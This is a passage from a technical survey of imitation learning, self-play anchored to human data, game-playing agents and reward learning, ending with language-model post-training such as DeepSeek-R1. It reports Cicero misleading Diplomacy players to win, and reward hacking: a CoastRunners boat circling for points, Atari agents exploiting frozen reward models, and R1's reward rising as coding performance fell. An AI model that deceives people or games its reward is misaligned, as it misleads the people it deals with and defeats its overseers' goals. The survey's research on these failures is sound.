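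The figures for broken commitments are rough. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. It could detect only promises about particular moves, so it would not count a false offer of alliance. The low rate is therefore compatible with the examples from Park and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that Cicero was probably more reliable than human players about its next moves, but still misled people in ways that helped it win.

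Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, so it had little need to persuade anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, only some of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Jonathan May, a co-author, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's strength comes from knowing which moves to make and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

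### Thirty minutes of human driving

The Diplomacy agents learned from tens of thousands of human games. Much less data might be enough if the anchor only has to indicate which conventions people use and self-play can teach the rest. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in simulated driving.

Clones were first trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving from Waymo, the self-driving car company. A new policy then learned from scratch through self-play while being kept close to one of these clones, which stayed fixed. Its reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Self-play supplied about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

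The penalty was a KL divergence with the anchor as its first argument, computed in the situations the learner reached. This resembles DAgger, except that the guidance comes from a clone instead of a person, and the clone's training recordings may contain no situations similar to those the learner reaches.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which a policy drove one vehicle and the others followed their recorded paths. They compared the policies with SMART, an imitation model that had been trained somewhat further in simulation. A clean finish means the vehicle reached its destination without leaving the road or touching anything, regardless of fault.

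| Training | Human driving data | Clean finishes | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
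| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 37.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a policy trained by imitation on 52 days of data. But the vehicle also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean finishes barely changed. With only ten minutes of data, that share fell. The half hour of data therefore changed the kind of failure more than the overall number. This may still be an improvement, because the remaining collisions were milder. The share with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

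The anchor also changed how the vehicle drove. Without it, the policy drove very fast through narrow gaps and finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average. With it, the average was 6.4 seconds, and the vehicle kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. The reward did not specify a speed, but discounting made an early arrival worth slightly more than a late one, so the policy learned to drive fast in self-play. The human recordings added a preference for slower driving that the designers had left out of the reward.

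A more humanlike policy did not always drive better. SMART scored higher than the anchored policies on a standard measure of realism (0.755 against 0.725) but had more collisions. The anchored policies also drove far better than the clones they were anchored to, so a clone did not need to drive well to be a useful anchor.

The 30-minute figure covers only the driving used to train the anchor. All the self-play policies, including the one with no anchor, also took their road maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings.

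The test favours human-like timing. The recorded drivers could not react to the program, and they had been responding to the person who drove the car the program now controlled. If the program reaches a junction two seconds earlier than that person did, it may meet a car that would have braked in real traffic but drives on in the recording. Some of the fall in collisions may therefore come from keeping to the recorded timing rather than from coordinating better with other drivers.

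In a further experiment, collision rates depended on the choice of partners. Policies trained directly against the recordings had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of the recorded scenes, but collided in 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. On the 200 hardest recorded scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, in some cases because a recorded car cut in too sharply for any driver to avoid it.

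## Agents trained on recordings of video games (2021 to 2026)

Chess websites and StarCraft replays store every action a player takes, so their data can be used directly for behaviour cloning. Far more gameplay exists only as video, which shows the screen but not the controls. To clone those players, engineers first have to work out which keys and buttons they pressed.

### Recovering actions from video

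OpenAI trained an agent on recordings of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a world of blocks and craft them into tools and buildings. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while a program recorded their keyboard and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of recordings to train a labelling model, which takes in a stretch of video and predicts the player's action in every frame.

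The labelling model sees later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier than a clone's. If the inventory window opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed E. A clone has to predict the key press before the window opens, and that depends on what the player is planning. The labelling model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings. On new recordings, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, filtered it to 70,000 hours of clean footage, and labelled the clean footage.

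NitroGen, a game-playing model from NVIDIA and several universities, learned from videos that show the player's actions on screen. Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (*NitroGen*, 2026) collected 71,000 hours of such video. Their software finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. They trained this network on 8 million labelled frames, which they made by pasting controllers in known positions onto game footage. The network read buttons with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position.

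OpenAI's labelling model works on ordinary Minecraft video, but using it for another game would require new recordings of people's inputs. NitroGen's method works the same way for any game, and its final 40,000 hours of video cover more than 1,000 games. However, the method can use only videos that show a controller, so most of its data comes from action games played on a gamepad.

### What wrong labels do to a clone

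Random labelling errors have a limited effect on the clone. If a labelling model misses one jump in ten at random, the clone learns to jump about 10% less often than people do. Baker and colleagues trained labelling models on different amounts of recorded play, then trained a clone on each model's labels. The clones crafted nothing when the labelling model was trained on less than 10 hours of recordings, and recordings beyond the first 100 hours improved them little or not at all.

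Errors in timing are more serious. The Chinese company ByteDance found that the recording software for its game agent *Game-TARS* (2025) logged actions slightly late. The frame paired with a mouse movement could therefore already show the view turning. A clone trained on such pairs can learn to recognise actions that have already happened, as a labelling model does, instead of choosing what to do next. It then predicts recordings well but fails in play, like the car that brakes only when its brake light is on. ByteDance corrected the delay by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and shifting the logged actions to match its movement.

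NitroGen's controller pictures also lag slightly behind the player's inputs, which Magne and colleagues list as a source of noise. They hid the controller from the clone, which might otherwise have learned to read the player's button presses from the picture.

A clone can learn the wrong behaviour even from correct labels if most of them are alike. The Minecraft players were idle in 35% of frames, but early clones were often idle more than 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues solved this by deleting the idle frames. Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was using the controls at least half the time, which cut their dataset from 71,000 hours to 40,000.

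*Game-TARS* objects that waiting is sometimes right. In its recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the one before, so a clone can achieve a low loss by repeating the previous action. Its training loss gives a new action full weight, the first repeat half, the next a quarter, and so on. Holding down a key for a minute therefore has less total weight than two new actions, and the clone has to learn when people change actions.

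### From a clone to diamond tools

The main VPT clone, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to chop down trees, turn logs into planks and sometimes build a crafting table, which players need for most later items. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Baker and colleagues then trained the clone further on narrower sets of recordings. After training on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of players' games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the original clone but showed no new skills. When trained instead on 420 hours in which paid players built a basic house, it made 213 times as many as the original and also began to make wooden and stone tools.

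If the two rates are comparable, 213 times as many is about 40 crafting tables an hour, far more than a player needs. The clone's short memory may be one cause. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that the clone takes in only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so it may lose track of the tables it has already made.

For reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues chose the harder goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. The player must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron ore, a furnace to smelt the ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way. To save computing time, the researchers used a clone about half the size.

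| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Clone | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
| Clone trained further on early-game video | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| The same, without a KL penalty | Made only planks, sticks and crafting tables from its logs |

Learning from scratch failed because even the first reward is almost impossible to find by chance. Even when the player is already facing a tree, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

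The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games and found diamonds in 15%. People were much better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of games. Each agent's results come from a single training run, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

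### Why the agent forgot

Without a KL penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 of its 1.4 million games. Baker and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones.

The clone had learned from videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to use a furnace. But it couldn't use that skill until it had made a furnace and found iron ore. Early in training, its rewards came from logs, planks and other simple items. All its skills depend on the same weights, so an update that makes it better at chopping trees can also change what it would do at a furnace. No reward corrects that change until it reaches a furnace with the right materials, and by then it may have lost the skill.

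The penalty makes sudden changes to unrelated skills less likely. It also helps the agent explore. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty makes it act like a person instead of pressing keys at random, so it is more likely to come across the next item.

The penalty is a KL divergence with the clone's policy as its first argument, multiplied by a weight that shrinks during training. The weight starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.05% of its current value after each of about 4,000 rounds, ending near 0.03. The agent could not pursue the reward when the weight was too high, and its skills were not protected when the weight was too low.

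This explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred the forgetting from the stalled progress and did not directly test whether the agent had lost those skills. The run without a penalty also used a much lower learning rate, because at the usual rate it did not learn to collect logs. The researchers chose the best of five rates for that run, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

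Baker and colleagues judged all these agents by the items they obtained, not by whether they played like people.

### One network for many games

NitroGen uses the same network for every game. To test whether its training helps with an unfamiliar game, Magne and colleagues left one game out, then trained the network further on a limited amount of data from that game. They compared the result with a network of the same design trained only on that game.

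When NitroGen was trained on 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, its earlier training raised success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks peculiar to the game. The tests measured only success, and these gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%. The 52% is a best case, since the average gain across different amounts of data was 25% in this game and 10% in a second game with an unusual style. The larger gains in combat and navigation make sense because these are similar in many games, while special rules are not.

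In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) avoided the labelling problem by recording players' inputs directly. Their open model, P2P, learned from more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in over 40 games. Using an idea from DAgger, they had a person take over when an early version of the model got stuck. These corrections make up less than 1% of the data.

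Cortex, the small Quake clone, learned from the Quake part of the same recordings. Malyshau added 11 million adjustable weights to a ready-made vision network and trained them in 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Cortex never finished the first level, but it always got past the opening door and the button room. On a route with waypoints numbered from 0 to 14, it reached a median of waypoint 5 in one set of 20 attempts and waypoint 6 in the other. NitroGen and the smallest P2P model reached a median of waypoint 1.

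In that comparison, each of the larger models had only five attempts, and an improvised converter had to turn NitroGen's gamepad actions into keyboard input. When all three models started partway through the level, Cortex no longer had a clear lead. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from heavy training on the opening, which appears in many Quake recordings. Malyshau measured progress, kills and survival, but not how closely the models' play resembled that of humans.

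*Game-TARS* took a model already trained on images and text and trained it further on over 20,000 hours of game recordings. The resulting agent had about twice the success rate of the best earlier agent on Minecraft tasks, and did nearly as well as first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. These results also measure success, not how closely the agent's play resembles a person's, even though it uses a keyboard and mouse as a person would.

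### Scale and causal confusion

Yue and colleagues examined whether larger clones are less prone to causal confusion. They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a fixed set of recordings. For the largest model, the loss on new recordings followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

where D is the amount of training data. The first term is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove. Doubling the data reduces the rest by about 15%, so halving it takes roughly 19 times as much data.

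P2P receives its own past actions as an input, so it may learn to repeat them. To measure how much it relied on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the past actions unchanged. They calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which would be zero for a model that only repeated its past actions. The divergence generally rose with both model size and the amount of data, except when data was very scarce.

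A higher score shows that the screen affects the model's choices more, but not that the model reacts correctly. Scores kept rising even after a model had begun to overfit and its predictions on new recordings were getting worse. Playing results also varied less regularly with model size. In a simple shooting game, the largest model did best, scoring 37, but the other three scored 24, 21 and 28 in order of size.

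Copying past actions can cause mistakes, and removing them from P2P's input would have prevented it from doing so. But Yue and colleagues found that including them made P2P play more like a person. It learned to hold a key down for a while before switching, as people do.

### Practice without human players

SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, also learns from its own attempts. Malyshau describes it as an agent built on Google's general model Gemini that follows instructions given as text or images. According to DeepMind, Gemini proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on that experience. The agent can therefore practise in a new game without new human recordings, as long as Gemini's scores are reliable. DeepMind mainly tested whether the agent completed the tasks, not whether it did so as a human would.

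In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on game recordings made without human players. They had a language model write small games, along with scripts that could play them using hidden information such as the exact position of every target. Their agent, Script2Play, learned to copy the scripts' key presses and mouse movements while seeing only the screen and an instruction.

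After training on 150 hours of these demonstrations, it completed 69.6% of a set of Minecraft tasks. The best version of *Game-TARS*, trained on about 22,000 hours of data, completed 64.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon, a general commercial model, completed 82.7%. VPT completed 3.5%, but it was not built to follow instructions, so this score is a poor measure of its other skills.

Liu and colleagues also trained two copies of one network, one on 8.7 hours of human play and the other on 8.7 hours of scripted play, matched by task. On tasks absent from both sets, the scripted version did better by 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on how long training lasted. The scripts didn't wander, and the researchers kept only recordings in which the script completed the task. On menu tasks, however, a clone trained on 40.4 hours of human play did better than the scripted version. The study measured only success,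 so it doesn't show whether scripted demonstrations make an agent play less like a person.

### Telling a clone what to do

The user of a clone may want it to act differently from most players. Baker and colleagues tried to steer VPT with text by training it further on videos captioned with the player's speech. It collected more seeds when given the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds", but showed no convincing sign of building a house when given "I'm going to make a house". When the text specified a wooden pickaxe and VPT had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would.

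Yue and colleagues had more success with a maze in Quake where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, P2P consistently failed to press all three. Pressing a button takes only a moment, so failing to predict the press barely raises the clone's loss. With the instruction "press the red button", P2P succeeded much more often.

*Game-TARS* tries to record players' intent directly. Players said what they were thinking while they played, at least three times a minute, and software transcribed their speech. The agent learned to produce such thoughts along with its actions. The transcripts add information that is missing from the video, though people do not always say, or know, why they did something.

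### Tasks with no score

Some goals are hard to turn into a reward. A program can easily check whether a player has a diamond pickaxe, but it is harder to check whether a house looks good. Training on the recordings of people building houses made VPT better at crafting. The reported results include the number of items it made, but no ratings of its houses.

To evaluate P2P on such tasks, human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better one, considering both how human the play looked and how far it got. They preferred the largest model. P2P is the only agent here that its developers tested for both success and resemblance to human play, but the judges gave a single preference, so the results don't show how much each counted. The judges were the researchers themselves, although they didn't know which model they were watching, and each video was the best of three attempts.

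The judges' preferences also showed that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately may not play better. Yue and colleagues trained one model first on machine-labelled video, about ten times as much as their own recordings. It predicted people's actions much more accurately than the same model without the extra training, but the judges did not clearly prefer it. The researchers suspect it made movements that looked out of place, learned from unrelated games.

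In the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, teams trained Minecraft agents to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matched the village's style. Teams received recordings of people doing each task but no reward function, and human judges compared videos of the results. The winning team in 2021 used cloning for moving around and handwritten rules for much of the rest. In 2022 teams could start from VPT, but the judges still rated human players well above every agent.

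## From game scores to human judgement and language models (2016 to 2026)

The Minecraft building tasks had no score. Some other games have a score that rewards something different from what people want, and reinforcement learning trains a program to increase the score.

### A boat race that the agent did not finish

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise these points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more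 than human players.

The targets work as a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent for steps on the way to a goal. As DeepMind (2020) explains, such a reward can change which policy is best. In the real game, a boat circling in the lagoon earned more points with every lap. If the game had instead given a point for every ten metres forward along the course and taken one away for every ten metres back, the boat's gains and losses would have cancelled out, because each lap returned it to the same place.

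Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the OpenAI post, suggest that learning from demonstrations could have avoided the problem, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. They did not test this, but the suggestion fits how cloning works. If one recorded player in a hundred had circled for points, a good clone that samples its actions would circle in about one race in a hundred. The clone might still fail to finish for other reasons, as the Quake clone did on its first level.

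A clone that matched the average human score would get about 17% fewer points than the circling agent, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants it to race. The real drawback is in racing skill, because imitation training doesn't encourage a clone to find a faster line than any of its players took, whereas a reward for finishing quickly does.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who cannot write down a suitable reward, or perform the task themselves, can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much reward each moment of play deserves. Three processes run at the same time:

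1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better or that they are equally good. The person can also skip a pair that is too hard to compare.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements collected so far.

Let R(A) be the total predicted reward over clip A. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

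$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. If they are 4 and 1, it is 0.95. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 rating points. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both totals does not change the probability.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice, as in behaviour cloning. The reward model therefore imitates people's judgements instead of their moves. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps a few careless answers from distorting the reward.

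"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested agents on seven Atari games. The agents learned from comparisons between pairs of clips of their play, without seeing the score. For some runs, a computer made the comparisons by preferring the clip that earned more points. With 3,300 such comparisons, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained directly on the score. In Seaquest and Qbert they approached that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it.

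With 5,500 comparisons by people, which took about five hours per game, results were usually similar or slightly worse. In Qbert the agent failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human judgement worked better than the score with the same kind of learning algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single run.

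Comparisons can also teach behaviour that the score does not reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars for much of the game instead of passing them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Cloning would have required a demonstrator who could steer the robot through a backflip.

The timing of the comparisons matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips included no such rallies, so people had no chance to judge them unfavourably.

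### Demonstrations and comparisons together

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human play to this method. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on rewards from a reward model. Throughout training, an extra term in its loss pushed the estimated value of the tester's actions above that of other actions, so the demonstrations kept influencing the agent, much as an anchor policy does.

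The table shows average scores for six of the games when a computer made the 6,800 comparisons based on the game score. For the last column, the reward model also learned to prefer clips of the tester's play to clips of the agent's early play.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
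| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Demonstrations helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Qbert and Hero. In the first two, an agent without demonstrations rarely reaches anything worth comparing, so human judgements of its play carry almost no information. Human replays solved the same problem for AlphaStar. Combining demonstrations with judgements beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, though it did badly in Private Eye unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations.

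In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the tester was a weak driver. Gradually removing the imitation term raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the tester never used the best strategy of digging a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall, so training the reward model to prefer the tester's clips was counterproductive. Breakout scores also varied a lot from run to run.

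With demonstrations, the agent still scored far below the tester in several games. The learning algorithm accounts for some of this gap. In Qbert, even an agent trained with the same demonstrations and the real score reached only 21,800.

Ibarz and colleagues also used human judges, whose comparisons worked clearly worse than the computer's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The judges were trying to encourage good habits. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Mistakes in 5% to 10% of the labels also hurt performance in that game.

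The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them to test whether a finished model could replace the judge. This did not work significantly better than continued feedback in any game. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. When comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark down such behaviour as it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind with continued feedback, but lasting ones only with frozen models.

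### The same sequence in a commercial game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the full training sequence of a chatbot to train an agent to play Bleeding Edge, a team-fighting game for the Xbox. Players start each match on a small island and take about ten seconds to leave it by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always used one particular pad.

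They began with a network trained to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. Its only input was the screen, and it controlled all the buttons and joysticks. It reached one of the three pads in 56% of attempts and, like people, used all three. They then trained it further on 300 successful trips, 100 to each pad, and its success rate rose to 89%. A network trained on those 300 trips alone failed about twice as often. It was worse at getting back on course after a mistake, presumably because the small set of clean recordings contained few recoveries.

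The reward model was then trained on comparisons between trips, made by a program rather than a person. The program ranked trips to the chosen pad above trips to other pads, and trips to any pad above those that reached none, with a preference for faster trips. The reward model started from the clone's network and needed only about 100 comparisons to match more than 90% of new ones. Models that started from random features did worse.

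About a day of reinforcement learning then made the agent use the left pad consistently. It reached the right pad only about 40% of the time, although that pad should have been equally easy to reach. Further training on a few clean recordings had made the clone more reliable but less varied. Players start from one of four points, and only 1% of the further-trained clone's successful trips to the right pad began on the right-hand side of the island. In the half of its games that started there, the agent therefore almost never did anything that the reward could reinforce.

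Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a stage in which the agent imitated the best-rated 20% of its own trips before reinforcement learning. They found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only the network's last layer, which limited how far the agent could change. The agent chose among routes that people already take, so the experiment does not show whether the method could teach a new one.

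### How language models follow this sequence

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the terms used for games, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The usual training sequence matches the one in Bleeding Edge:

| Stage | Bleeding Edge agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a large, mixed record | 9,875 hours of play | Web pages and books |
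| Imitate selected examples | 300 trips to a jump pad | Good answers to requests |
| Obtain a reward | Comparisons of trips | Comparisons of answers, or automatic checks |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward for the whole trip | Reward for the whole answer, usually with a KL penalty |

The first stage produces a *base model*, which imitates human writing, and all later training is called *post-training*. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence for chatbots in 2022, with a reward model trained on human comparisons as in the Atari work. The anchor policy is usually the model at the end of the imitation stages, so the penalty makes the model less likely to replace fluent, relevant text with strings that happen to score highly under the reward model.

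How a developer applies the penalty affects the model's answers. A common method subtracts a small amount from the reward at every token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that these amounts add up over an answer, which may discourage long ones. This was a problem for them because they wanted their model to reason at length.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a pair of models that resemble AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no example answers to imitate. Guo and colleagues suspected that training on human solutions would limit the model, partly because people seldom write down how they check and correct their own reasoning.

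For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for a correct result and for the required layout, in which the reasoning comes before the answer. Training then compared each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the layout rewards are equal, each correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are wrong instead, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so this training requires a model that can already produce some correct answers.

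The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. Nobody had given it examples of this style of checking during post-training.

R1-Zero had a weak KL penalty, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The reference could therefore move far from the base model over the 10,400 steps of training. This was more like DeepNash's moving reference in Stratego than AlphaStar's fixed reference, which was trained on human games.

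The model's output was hard to read. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its base model, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. The model was also poor at following instructions about answer format.

To build R1, Guo and colleagues prepared a few thousand examples in a more conversational style. Little of the reasoning in them came from people. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and filters kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators then rewrote some in a natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The table shows the model's later stages. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate versions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site with Elo-style ratings.

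| Version | Training | Instructions followed | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 46.6% | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Base model, then imitation of the edited examples | 71.7% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 |
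| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 83.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 |

The small set of examples greatly improved instruction-following. Dev1 is the base model trained to imitate R1-Zero's edited solutions, not a retrained R1-Zero, so its lower mathematics score does not show that the training damaged R1-Zero's abilities. Dev1 scored above the base model's 15.6% but below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples.

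Later training recovered the AIME score but not the olympiad score. Each test covers a single year's competition, so the differences come from only a few problems. Because R1 had far more varied training than R1-Zero, the final row does not isolate the effect of the examples.

Examples alone did not stop the language mixing. In a test on a smaller model that had imitated the same examples, reinforcement learning gradually brought the mixing back. Adding a reward for the share of words in the right language prevented this, with little effect on performance in mathematics and a slight loss in programming. Training for correct answers could gradually undo what the model had learned from imitation, as self-play had undone the conventions of the Diplomacy agent that started from human play.

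DeepSeek trained R1 with reward models on general requests, where a program cannot check the answer. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model rather than directly by people. During longer training against this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Atari agents had exploited frozen reward models in a similar way. Guo and colleagues therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

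### Where the comparison with AlphaGo Zero breaks down

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly written by people. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues say enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. In its use of human data, R1-Zero is closer to the version of AlphaStar that began reinforcement learning from the clone's weights.

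Humans also supplied R1-Zero's training questions. AlphaGo Zero generated its own positions through self-play, whereas R1-Zero needed tens of thousands of questions with answers that a program could check. Its developers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well without imitating worked examples in post-training, but not that it could do so without human text. A network with random weights would almost never write a readable answer, let alone a correct one, and would have the same trouble as the Minecraft agent that never reliably collected a log.

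### How far post-training moves models from human behaviour

Two studies from 2026 measured how a base model's resemblance to people changes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They calculated the average loss of base models and their post-trained versions on each participant's responses, the same measure used to score a clone on human moves.

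The post-trained versions predicted people less well than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Researchers usually call an effect of around 0.2 small, but the gap has grown. Among instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base models predicted people better than the older ones.

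Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. If post-training only made a model surer of the same answers, its most probable answer would match people's choices at least as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, and a model trained to give correct answers, as assistants partly are, may lose the ability to predict those mistakes.

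Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a larger contrast in games. They used 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, to predict 10,050 human decisions in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also led by about five comparisons to one when both models received identical prompts, so prompt format does not explain the result. These counts do not measure the size of each difference.

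The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. They were also better in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to equilibrium play, which describes people's behaviour in those games fairly well. Once players have a history together, they retaliate, return favours and lose trust, and base models predict this better.

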